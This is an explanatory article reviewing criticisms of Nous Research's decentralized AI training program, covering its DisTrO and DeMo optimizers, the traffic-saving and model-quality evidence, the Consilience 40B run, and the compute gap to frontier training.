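# Criticisms of Jeffrey Quesnelle and Nous Research's decentralized training program

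## What Nous Research set out to do and why

Nous Research is an American artificial intelligence company that publishes its models, code and methods for anyone to use. In 2024 it began working on decentralized training, which means training one AI model on machines in many places, with different owners, connected only by the ordinary internet. Large AI companies instead put tens of thousands of processors in one site. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a programmer and co-founder of Nous, has done much of the public advocacy for the program. Critics question the evidence for it, the scale it can reach, the way it raises money and its effect on safety. Some criticize Nous by name, while others object to decentralized training in general.

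### From a Discord server to a company

Quesnelle had been coding for some twenty years, part of that time on autonomous driving, when he took up language models as a hobby. He wanted an AI that could write "choose your own adventure" stories, he says in the March interview *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025), but the models he could run at home couldn't keep track of a story for long enough. LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, could read about 2,000 word fragments before it broke down. The model tracks word order with a number for each position, and Quesnelle found that if he halved those numbers after training, it could read about 4,000. He posted the trick on Reddit. Bowen Peng, who had a more advanced version and is now Nous's chief scientist, wrote to him, and a developer who goes by Teknium invited him to a private Discord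 server with about thirty open-source researchers. That server became Nous Research, which Quesnelle describes as "just homies on Discord who got big."

Accounts of the founding date differ. Karan Malhotra, another co-founder, spoke of a volunteer group that formed in 2022, according to Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to take its Hermes AI agent to businesses*, gives 2023. Quesnelle said in May 2026 that the company was about two years old. The volunteer group probably came first and the company some time later. The group became known for Hermes, a series of models built by further training Meta's Llama and other free models, and for YaRN, a method that lets models read longer texts. By April 2025 it had about twenty staff and new funding from Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment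 firm.

Quesnelle's title has changed. Undated pages from two shows, TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI* and Real Vision, call him chief executive. Practical AI's *Hermes Agent* (2026), a podcast episode from 21 May, is the latest dated evidence of his role and introduces him as co-founder and chief technology officer. According to Dina, Dillon Rolnick was chief executive in October 2026. He had been chief operating officer as late as March, according to TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026).

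### How many machines train one model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. At each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and compares its prediction for every next word fragment with the real one. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to get the gradient, a list of the same length that gives the change in each parameter that would reduce the error. An optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, then changes the parameters slightly. The usual optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose co-inventor Diederik Kingma later worked with Nous.

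Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion fragments, comes out at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI processor of 2024, sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice and would need about three thousand years.

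So developers split the work. In data parallelism, the simplest way to do it, every node holds the whole model and trains on different text. (A node is one participant in the run, anything from a single graphics processor to a whole data center.) Because the texts differ, the gradients differ too. If each node followed only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart, and the run would end with many mediocre models in place of one good one. The standard remedy is an operation called all-reduce, which averages the gradients of all K nodes,

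g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K,

and gives every node the result. All of them then make the same update and start the next step with identical copies. Mathematically it is as if one enormous machine had read all the text in that step.

Sharing gradients between nodes requires a lot of network traffic. For a model with 15 billion parameters, at two bytes for each number, the gradient fills 30 gigabytes. In the common ring form of all-reduce, each node sends nearly twice that, about 60 gigabytes, at every step. A data-center link of 400 gigabits a second carries this in 1.2 seconds, while a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second needs 80 minutes. Over 100,000 steps, a plausible number for a large run, the home uploads alone would take about fifteen years. Every node waits for the slowest, so a single bad connection would delay the whole run.

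AI companies avoid the problem by spending money on identical processors, which they put together and join with special cabling at 400 or 800 gigabits a second. Quesnelle argued in the March 2025 interview that this habit had also shaped the software. Programmers write training code as if for one giant processor and rely on the cabling to make the separate processors work like one. Nobody had much reason to ask whether the nodes needed to exchange everything. He compared the situation to a world with unlimited bandwidth, in which no one would have bothered to invent the JPEG. Nous's optimizers apply the mathematics of JPEG compression to gradients and send only a small part of the information.

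Compression does not shrink the model itself, and under data parallelism each node must still hold all of it. Quesnelle conceded in the same interview that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would not fit on one HGX, Nvidia's multi-processor server. Two such servers, linked by a fast connection, would have to act as one node. A volunteer with a gaming computer could not join a run of that size, at least with these methods, and Schwartz reported that Nous would at first admit only people with access to data centers.

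### Quesnelle's argument

Quesnelle's interviews contain an argument with three premises and a conclusion, though he has never laid it out formally.

1. Control of powerful AI is concentrating in a few firms and states. In March 2025 Quesnelle described a belief common in the industry, that whoever first builds AI able to improve itself will dominate everyone else, and likened the prize to America's position after it built the atomic bomb. He took the sums that OpenAI was trying to raise as a sign of the stakes. The alternative to wide access, as he saw it, was to let one group have the technology and "hope the one who gets it is on your side". Governments worry him as much as companies do. In May 2026 he told Practical AI that Nous had gone into distributed training partly out of concern that someone might try to outlaw open-source AI.

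2. Open models depend on companies that may stop releasing them. Peng, Quesnelle and Midha (2024), in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*, printed his best-known version of the point, from a podcast of September 2024: "What if we don't get Llama 4?" Small developers like Nous did not train models from nothing. They adapted what Meta and one or two others gave away, and Quesnelle thought the gift made little economic sense for the giver. If it stopped, the closed companies would keep improving and the open developers would be "dead in the water".

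3. Pooled compute would remove that dependence. Text was not the obstacle, Quesnelle said in March 2025, because anyone can collect it from the internet, and the core code of a model runs to a few dozen lines. What open developers lacked was processors and a way to coordinate them. In September 2024 he put the shortfall at 20,000 H100s. Nous did have a large following willing to lend its machines, and the only thing connecting those people was the internet. Two inventions would therefore be enough: an optimizer that cut the traffic about a thousandfold, and a system that let strangers train together without a central server or much trust. For the second he turned to blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain jointly.

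4. So open, decentralized training is worth building. Quesnelle's stated goal in March 2025 was equal access for every person to "the same level of frontier intelligence", through a system that no single state controls and that nobody can shut down.

Premise 2 has held up only partly since then. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed. A year later, Quesnelle told Practical AI that Meta had spent between $200 million and $400 million on "essentially a paperweight" and had then asked itself why it was paying for open models at all, which is close to what he had feared. But Chinese companies kept releasing open models, in his view for the publicity, and Nvidia promised about $20 billion, as he recalled, for Western ones. He found Nvidia's motive credible because nearly every model ends up running on its chips. If he is right, Nvidia is much less likely to stop than a patron without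 a commercial reason to give, and the need for pooled compute is less pressing.

There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth. Someone could accept that power is concentrating, that open models depend on corporate goodwill and that pooling would free them, and still think it a bad idea to put frontier AI beyond anyone's control. Quesnelle argued in March 2025 that governments can guard the rare materials needed for bombs, but that no one can lock up AI because it is matrix multiplication. On that view, the only choice is between AI for a few and AI for everyone, and he prefers the second, as he says America did with firearms. Much of the safety dispute is about whether those are the only choices. They may not be, since frontier training needs a great many specialized chips, as his own figure of 20,000 H100s implies.

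### Timeline

- August 2024: Nous publishes a preliminary report on DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet), its family of low-communication training methods.
- November 2024: Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma release the paper on DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), the optimizer that Nous Research's *Nous Blog* describes as DisTrO's predecessor, although the paper came out later.
- December 2024: Nous trains a model with 15 billion parameters over the internet.
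- May 2025: Nous opens a test version of Psyche, its network for coordinating decentralized runs, which uses the Solana blockchain.
- May 2025: Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, starts training on Psyche.
- February 2026: Nous releases Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user with whatever model the user picks, and which has since become the company's main business.

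### Where the critics aim

Critics raise three objections to premise 3. They say Nous's early claims for DisTrO went beyond its published evidence, which casts doubt on the technical half of the premise, that nodes can share so little and still train an equally good model. Against the other half, they point out that decentralized runs use far less compute than the largest runs of their time, so pooling might work as described and still not replace what Meta gave away. They also argue that tokens, the tradable units a blockchain network can use to pay contributors or raise money, distort research by rewarding whatever sells, so open developers would have exchanged dependence on Meta for dependence on speculators. Critics object to step 4 as well, warning that training nobody controls would deprive governments of their best means of overseeing dangerous AI. This objection holds even if all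 three premises are true.

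## Whether DisTrO's early claims outran the evidence

Nous announced DisTrO before it published the method. In August 2024, *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) claimed that DisTrO cuts the traffic between processors by "four to five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 10,000 to 100,000), trains a model as well as AdamW does, and makes training practical over consumer internet connections. All three claims rested on one experiment with a small model.

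### One experiment and its reception

The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model from scratch twice, each time on 32 H100s for 25,000 steps and about 105 billion tokens. The first run used AdamW with all-reduce. The second used DisTrO-AdamW with no all-reduce and otherwise the same settings.

| | AdamW with all-reduce | DisTrO-AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Data each node receives per step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
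| Final loss (average prediction error) | 2.449 | 2.373 |
| Duration | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |

DisTrO received 857 times less data, ended with a lower loss, and scored higher on five of six standard tests. But outsiders could not check the result because the team withheld the method and code, promising them with a later paper. The team also admitted that they did "not fully understand the theory" behind the result.

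The press was still enthusiastic. VentureBeat wrote that people could now train powerful models outside the big companies, over ordinary connections, and DailyAI's *The future of AI training* called the approach game-changing in its headline. VentureBeat did mention that Nous had not revealed the method and did not know how it would behave in larger models. By December, VentureBeat was reporting a saving of up to 10,000 times in pre-training, the initial training from scratch. The August report had given that figure only for later fine-tuning.

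Technical writers were more careful. The programmer Simon Willison raised the prospect of thousands of home users pooling their processors, but only "if DisTrO works as advertised" (Willison (2024), in *NousResearch/DisTrO*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the report within a week, in his newsletter of 2 September, and said only that DisTrO might improve on earlier methods (Clark (2024), in *Import AI 384*).

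### How DeMo works

The main reply to the charge of secrecy came in November, when Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024) published *DeMo*, a paper on the algorithm of the same name, with its code and the configuration files for every experiment. DisTrO builds on DeMo, but the August run used DisTrO-AdamW, so the paper explains the idea without letting anyone repeat that run exactly.

DeMo has each node keep its own momentum, a running total of past gradients that many optimizers use to smooth out noise. Normally, every node has the same momentum because all-reduce has already averaged the gradients.

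1. Each node computes a gradient g from its own text and adds it to its own momentum: m ← βm + g. The factor β, 0.999 in the first experiments, makes old gradients fade slowly.
2. The node cuts the momentum into square chunks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. This rewrites the 4,096 numbers in a chunk as a mixture of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, with a coefficient for the strength of each.
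3. The node keeps only the k largest coefficients in each chunk and sends them to the other nodes, together with their positions.
4. It subtracts what it has sent from its own momentum: m ← m − q.
5. Every node collects the coefficients from all the others, averages those that share a position and reverses the transform. All nodes get the same result, Q.
6. Each parameter moves a fixed distance up or down, depending only on the sign of its entry in Q. The copies of the model stay identical, although the momenta differ.

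Step 4 keeps the method from discarding small coefficients, so weak but persistent signals are sent late. Suppose k is 1 and, ignoring β, each new gradient adds 10 to one pattern and 4 to another. The node sends 10 at the first step and again at the second, while the weaker pattern builds up to 8. At the third step the weaker pattern reaches 12, so the node sends that instead.

Peng and his co-authors guessed that neighboring numbers in the momentum resemble each other, as neighboring pixels in a photograph do, and that the cosine transform exploits this. They offered no proof and wrote that "a large leap of faith was needed". Tests in their revised paper give some reason to doubt the guess, because random patterns worked about as well as the cosine ones even though they cannot exploit any resemblance between neighbors.

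The revision also adds a proof that training converges, but the proof has little bearing on real runs, so the case for DeMo depends on experiments. The proof assumes that the average size of the gradient never exceeds some limit R. With β at 0.999 and k at 8, it then derives an upper bound on that size of more than 500 times R, which is weaker than the original assumption.

### The saving in traffic

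An 857-fold saving is just under three orders of magnitude. The August report mentions preliminary tests that reached 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training and 10,000 times in fine-tuning, but gives no data for either. Even if those figures are right, only fine-tuning reaches four orders of magnitude, and nothing reaches five. Nous's own code page, as quoted by Willison, gave a lower range at the time: "three to four orders of magnitude".

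The 857 also depends on an odd baseline. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of this model fills 2.4 GB, and 74.4 GB is exactly 31 such gradients. The figure describes a network in which each node downloads a complete gradient from each of the 31 others. Ring all-reduce adds the gradients up on the way, so a node receives only

2 × (31/32) × 2.4 GB ≈ 4.65 GB.

Compared with this, 86.8 MB is a reduction by a factor of about 54. The report does not make this comparison, though it includes the numbers needed to do so. The 857-fold figure is the reduction in each node's own message, from 2.4 GB to 2.8 MB. It is a fair measure of what a node uploads if a server collects the messages, but a poor measure of what the node downloads.

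Downloads are the weak point because nodes do not add up DisTrO's messages on the way. Each node needs the message of every other. With K nodes, a gradient of size S and messages of size c, the download is smaller than under ring all-reduce by a factor of

2S / (K × c),

which falls as nodes join. For the August model it is 54 with 32 nodes and 1.7 with 1,000. Beyond about 1,700 nodes, each would download more than it does with the ordinary method.

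The DeMo paper uses a more sensible baseline for AdamW, a single gradient per step, and reports what each processor sends. Its models, with 300 million and about 1 billion parameters, were trained on 100 billion word fragments with 64 H100s. At k = 8, a processor keeps 8 of the 4,096 coefficients in each chunk. Judging by the published totals, each coefficient and its position take up about 12 bytes, so a chunk needs 96 bytes instead of 8,192. This matches the 85-fold reduction given in the abstract of the revised version, *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which was presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The same abstract gives the reduction as "up to two orders of magnitude", where the 2024 abstract had "several", but the conclusion still has "several".

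The table sets these savings beside what the formula gives for downloads, treating each processor as a node.

| Run | Nodes | Times less data sent | Times less data received than with ring all-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisTrO, 1.2 billion parameters | 32 | 857 | 54 |
| DeMo, 300 million, k = 8 | 64 | 85 | 2.7 |
| DeMo, 1 billion, k = 16 | 64 | 44 | 1.4 |
| DeMo, 1 billion, k = 1 | 64 | about 700 | 22 |
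| DeMo, 1 billion, k = 16, if four data centers each acted as one node | 4 | 44 | 22 |

Clark (2024) returned to the subject in December in *Import AI 395* and put the saving at about 20 times, based on the results for k = 32. With 64 nodes, each node would download about 1.5 times as much at that setting as with ring all-reduce. For the same k and eight workers, the revised paper reports a saving of 128 times for sending and 16 times for receiving, but these figures count coefficients without their positions. Measured in bytes, the saving for sending is only 21 times.

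Outside researchers have made the same criticism of downloads. *FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeMo's bandwidth needs rise in proportion to the number of processors, and that every processor must have room for the whole model. The researchers, computer scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, are hardly opponents of Nous, since they built a variant of DeMo in which the processors inside one machine split the model between them and only whole machines exchange compressed messages. The underlying idea has also proved useful in DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method that saves traffic by letting nodes train alone for many steps between exchanges. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues added DeMo-style compression to DiLoCo and cut its traffic by up to a further 16 times.

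The compression is real, but Nous overstated it. Based on the data Nous published, the compression it claimed for pre-training was at least ten times too high, and the claim was off by much more for downloads in a large network.

### The quality of the trained model

It is strange that DisTrO, which discards nearly all the information in each message, ended with a lower loss than AdamW, which keeps all of it. A likely explanation is that AdamW was not well tuned. The August report compares a single run of each at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and mentions no search for the rate that suits AdamW.

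The DeMo paper had a similar weakness at first. In the smaller model, DeMo reached a loss of 2.88 at k = 8, compared with 2.98 for AdamW. In the larger one, it reached 2.63 at k = 16, compared with 2.73. But the team ran AdamW with the default settings of OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers had planned for a much longer training run, and changed only the learning-rate schedule, which they shortened to fit.

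For the revised version, Peng and colleagues tried eight learning rates and five values of another AdamW setting on the 300-million-parameter model. They found that DeMo "underperforms AdamW at equal update counts". This is the paper's most important concession, and it fits poorly with the conclusion, where they still claim "no noticeable slowdown in convergence". Muon, a newer optimizer that also exchanges full gradients, did better than AdamW. Among methods that save traffic, DeMo beat its direct rivals, reaching a lower error than DiLoCo at similar compression and slightly outperforming PowerSGD, an older technique that approximates the gradient with smaller matrices.

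Stronger compression reduces accuracy. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the score on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 48% at k = 32 to 41% at k = 1. AdamW scored 43%. Scores on two other tests changed much less. The loss at k = 1 was 2.76, slightly worse than AdamW's 2.73, even though AdamW used its default settings. The k = 1 results matter most for judging the August report because the messages, at 3.44 MB, are closest in size to DisTrO's 2.8 MB. The published method therefore did not quite match AdamW at roughly the compression Nous had advertised. DisTrO-AdamW may be better than DeMo, but the DeMo paper does not test it.

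The August report also speculated that larger models would need relatively less communication. The DeMo results are weak evidence of the opposite. At k = 1, the 300-million-parameter model roughly matched AdamW (2.97 against 2.98), while the 1-billion-parameter model did worse than AdamW. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the differences are small.

The Danish group's later tests favor Nous on the whole. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps with the group's variant of DeMo. On two machines, every DeMo setting tested reached a lower training loss than AdamW, but on 64 machines the loss was slightly higher than AdamW's. The tests used the OLMo project's standard settings, so the baseline may again explain part of the advantage on two machines. The choice of coefficients also mattered less than DeMo's design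 suggests. In a translation task, sending randomly chosen entries gave better results than sending the largest coefficients, although sending the largest worked better for images and ordinary language modeling.

On this evidence, DeMo trains models of about a billion parameters nearly as well as AdamW does, step for step. That is good enough on a slow network, where a slightly worse step is worthwhile if it takes a tenth of the time. The early suggestion that the method fully matches AdamW was too strong, though much closer to the truth than the claim about traffic.

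### Training over home connections

The August report doesn't include a training run over home internet. In its experiment, AdamW finished a step about every 2.5 seconds, and a node receiving 4.65 GB in that time needs a link of at least 15 gigabits per second. For home users, the report only calculates that, with download speeds of 100 megabits per second and upload speeds of 10, downloading 86.8 MB would take 6.94 seconds and uploading 2.8 MB would take 2.24 seconds.

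Peng and colleagues called this the worst case, but it depends on a server that relays each node's message to the others. Without one, a node has to upload its message 31 times, which takes 69 seconds. With the server, a step would take about ten seconds and the whole run nearly three days instead of 17 hours, which is slow but tolerable for volunteers who own H100s.

DisTrO slows down as more nodes join. Each node downloads 2.8 MB from every other node, so 1,000 nodes would need about 224 seconds for each step. The method is therefore least suited to training across thousands of home users, the case that excited Willison and others.

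In the revised DeMo paper, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they had concentrated on uploads and that downloads grow with the number of workers, as they do in any method that sends only the largest coefficients. They now describe DeMo as meant mainly for "a small number of geographically distributed compute centers", each of which would act as one large worker and use ordinary all-reduce internally. A central server, which Quesnelle wanted to avoid, could also limit the size of downloads. In the version that the convergence proof covers, the server combines the workers' messages and sends back only a sign for each parameter. At one bit per sign, the download for the August model would be about 150 MB, or 12 seconds at 100 megabits per second, however many nodes take part.

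In their first study, From and colleagues tested training over slow links. They connected two machines with two processors each, limited the connection between them and trained T5-Small, a small language model. These are the average times per step for their variant and for AdamW.

| Connection | Variant, k = 1 | Variant, k = 8 | Variant, k = 32 | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 0.96 s | 4.68 s | 21.29 s | 11.35 s |
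| 500 megabits a second | 0.24 s | 1.02 s | 3.22 s | 2.30 s |
| 1,000 megabits a second | 0.17 s | 0.59 s | 2.16 s | 1.28 s |

At 100 megabits per second, a speed many home connections have, the variant with k = 1 took 69 minutes to reach a loss that AdamW took 439 minutes to reach, which is a large gain. AdamW ended with the best loss, by a small margin. With k = 32, the variant was slower than AdamW at every speed. From and colleagues also ran the original form of DeMo at 500 megabits per second, and each step took 1.75 to 2.5 times as long as with their variant.

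From and colleagues found DeMo about 2.6 times faster than AdamW with two machines on a fast link, but substantially slower than AdamW with 64 machines. They blamed the step in which every node collects messages from all the others. That explanation fits the formula for downloads. They kept one number in 32, so the saving factor with 64 machines is 2 × 32 / 64 = 1, which means no saving, and it falls below 1 once the positions are counted.

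Nous's strongest evidence at a larger size is its 15-billion-parameter run of December 2024, which it showed live on a website. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and Andromeda supplied the hardware, which, according to VentureBeat, included H100s and was in several places in the United States and Europe. Clark judged the model's scores comparable to those of similar models trained in one place. He thought it very promising that the method worked above 10 billion parameters, but said nobody yet knew whether it would work at the size of frontier models.

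Critics doubted that DisTrO would work outside a single data center or on anything larger than a toy model, and the run showed that it could. The participants were cloud companies with professional equipment, so the run is not evidence that training works at home. The claim about consumer connections is still a calculation for 32 nodes and a small model, supported by the Danish tests on two machines. There is much better evidence for training across a handful of data centers, which is the use Quesnelle and his co-authors now recommend for DeMo.

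## The gap to frontier scale and the role of tokens

Training across a handful of data centers works, but the runs so far have been small. Critics conclude that pooling cannot give open developers what Quesnelle wants for them:

1. Quesnelle wants everyone to have AI at the level of the frontier, which takes frontier runs, those that use about as much compute as the largest of their time.
2. The largest decentralized runs use about a thousandth as much.
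3. Decentralized networks are unlikely to gather enough processors to close the gap within a few years.
4. So pooled compute will not free open developers from the companies that give models away.

The figures come mostly from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, published in December 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch was optimistic that decentralized training could work at frontier scale, but much more doubtful that anyone could assemble the processors it would need.

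### Whether the methods can scale

Epoch calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. DeMo is only one of several ways around this.

DiLoCo, the Google DeepMind method, cuts traffic 500-fold when the nodes exchange data only after every 500 updates, but it slightly lowers the model's quality, and more so as nodes are added. Going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a centralized one to reach the same quality.

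Pluralis Research, a rival of Nous, splits the model across machines instead. Each node holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next, so no machine needs room for the whole model. As a model gets wider, this traffic grows in proportion to the width, while the computation grows with the square of the width, so nodes training larger models spend relatively less time waiting for data. Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and one with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines.

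Epoch estimated how far existing methods could scale, starting from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that another rival, Prime Intellect, trained with 6 × 10²² FLOP. Stronger compression would allow about 64 times more compute, and sending data while the processors work would add a further factor of four. The resulting 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still only about a fortieth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Epoch's optimism about closing the remaining gap depends on combining methods that nobody has tested together at scale.

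The best test since then is a 72-billion-parameter model from the company Covenant AI, described in March 2026 in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues). Anyone with a server of eight B200s, Nvidia processors newer than the H100, could join. At least 70 participants did, with about 17 active in a typical round. The training method combines DiLoCo with compression much like DeMo's, which sends the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

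The 70 seconds do not fit the stated limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At the reported compression, each message is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them would take ten minutes. The figures fit if each of the eight processors in a server had that bandwidth to itself. If the eight shared one such connection, they would still have been busy about 60% of the time, so the method would have worked more slowly.

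The table compares this run with others. The compute column uses the 6 × N × D rule. The last column gives MMLU scores from Lidin and colleagues. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice exam, so guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Word fragments | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralized | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Decentralized | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
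| Covenant-72B | Decentralized | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Centralized | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Centralized | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | Centralized | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B on this exam with just over half the compute. Its last stage of training used selected text, about a quarter of which was instructions, and this may have helped. It did slightly worse than both large centralized models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was competitive by that year's standards.

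### Whether anyone can gather the compute

Epoch found that the compute of decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and closing it would take t years, where

4^t = 1,000, so t = ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.

Epoch's own figure is five and a half years, which means the middle of 2031.

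Growth from a tiny base is a poor guide to what follows, so Epoch also looked for ceilings. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest of its kind. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A hundred days at that rate would give

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about half of what Llama 3.1 took. The 20,000 H100s that Quesnelle wanted in 2024 would be more than three times as fast. Bitcoin gives a higher ceiling. Its miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data center that could train at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining machines cannot train models, so the comparison only indicates how much money a token can attract.

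From these two cases Epoch inferred that decentralized runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, enough to sustain the current growth rate for three to six years. But at that rate, 20-fold a year, such growth would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years. The frontier would keep advancing as decentralized runs grew, and even a network as rich as Bitcoin's would reach its growth limit while still about 20 times behind. The case against catching up this decade is therefore stronger than Epoch made it.

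Epoch estimated that the world's processors are equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest data center holds less than 2% of that total. But the owners usually have better-paid uses for their processors, and the networks that pool them are small. Epoch rated Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second during the training run, over 4,000 times less than a frontier data center.

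Growth in 2026 seems to have fallen well short of the trend. Staying on it would have required a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B used a twenty-fifth of that, and nobody seems to have published a larger decentralized run since. If frontier runs did grow fivefold over the year, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold.

### What became of Consilience 40B

Nous planned a much larger run than Covenant's. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, Consilience would train on 20 trillion word fragments of web text and computer code, which would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nous screened the participants. It did not name the suppliers of Consilience's processors in its launch announcements, though it had named the cloud companies behind its 15-billion-parameter run.

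The run appears to have stopped early. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had seen 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the planned total. Epoch's upper estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP would imply about 2.5 trillion tokens and make the Consilience run slightly larger than Covenant-72B's. The Psyche Foundation, which publishes the files, last updated that version on 14 August 2025, and the models it added in the following weeks have only 4 billion parameters. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called Consilience a milestone and said it was moving "from provability to performance", starting with small experiments to find a better mix of training text. It did not say it had abandoned the run, and Lidin and colleagues still described the run as ongoing in March 2026.

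Consilience was a poor model. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing, and it scored below INTELLECT-1, a model a quarter of its size, on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. These scores are weaker evidence about DeMo than they seem, because a model stopped early in a long training schedule usually does worse than one that has finished a short schedule. Nous had also chosen broad data over text that raises test scores, and had postponed the final stage of training on selected text, which helped prepare Covenant-72B. Consilience did show that a model with 40 billion parameters could be trained over the internet, which was the limited aim Nous claimed for it afterwards, but it did not give open developers a base model worth using.

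### Where Nous trains Hermes

The Nous models that people use owe little to decentralized training. Other companies did the pre-training, and Nous trained Hermes 4 further in the conventional way, with AdamW. The exception is Hermes 4.3, a later model with 36 billion parameters, built on one from ByteDance. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes it as the first production model that Nous trained further entirely on Psyche.

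Nous trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once on Psyche and once centrally, and reported that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. The Psyche run used 24 nodes in several data centers and processed 144,000 word fragments a second, roughly the work of 80 H100s. Nous said the slow connections did not slow training because the nodes exchanged data while they computed. The comparison is good evidence that the method works for adapting a finished model, but it rests on one pair of runs, and adapting a model takes far less compute than pre-training one.

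Nous Research's blog lists posts up to November 2026, and no title after Hermes 4.3 mentions Psyche. Nous promised in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* to open the network to unscreened participants over time, but no title announces that it has done so.

### The turn to Hermes Agent

Nous's new $90 million funding round will pay for Hermes for Businesses, a company version of its Hermes agent, rather than for decentralized training. Dina reported the round in October 2026, and its investors include Nvidia and Microsoft's venture fund. The Wall Street Journal put Nous's value at $1.5 billion.

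This turn is weak evidence against the training method. By Nous's count, people had cloned Hermes Agent more than 24 million times, and almost any start-up would follow demand like that, whatever it thought of its optimizer. The turn is better evidence that compute is hard to gather, because Nous had a working network, a large following and about $70 million from earlier rounds, and its flagship run still ended far short of the plan. The new money would not have bought a frontier run either. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, $90 million pays for about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for the largest runs of 2025. Prime Intellect made a similar choice when it trained INTELLECT-3, its larger successor model, centrally.

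Nous has responded to doubts about scale by arguing that its approach is efficient. Psyche is meant to use processors that would otherwise sit idle, and their owners can leave between stages of a run if they get a better offer. *Democratizing AI* says this makes training possible "at a fraction of the cost of centralized approaches", but gives no prices. Letting owners leave also makes a run harder to plan. Covenant AI, for example, had to extend its training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected.

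A more modest defense is that open models can be useful without leading. Nous designed Consilience to run on a single gaming processor, and it praised ByteDance's model for being small enough for a MacBook. Epoch also expects that decentralized training could produce larger open models that trail the frontier. This goal is reasonable, but lower than Quesnelle's. According to TWiT, he said that open models must match or exceed closed ones to win mass adoption, and Nous still states an aim to "outpace closed tech-giants" in a job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*. A developer who only needs a useful model can also adapt a free Chinese one, as Nous did, without pooling any compute. As long as new free Chinese models keep appearing, the critics are right that decentralized pre-training has not replaced anything.

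### Tokens as a way to recruit compute

Tokens are appealing because Bitcoin has attracted $30 billion of equipment. Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that Nous thought of idle compute "less as a donation but more as a transaction".

Psyche uses the Solana blockchain for bookkeeping. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, keeps the list of participants, moves the training run from one stage to the next and supplies the random numbers used to assign training text to nodes. The nodes send compressed gradients directly to each other.

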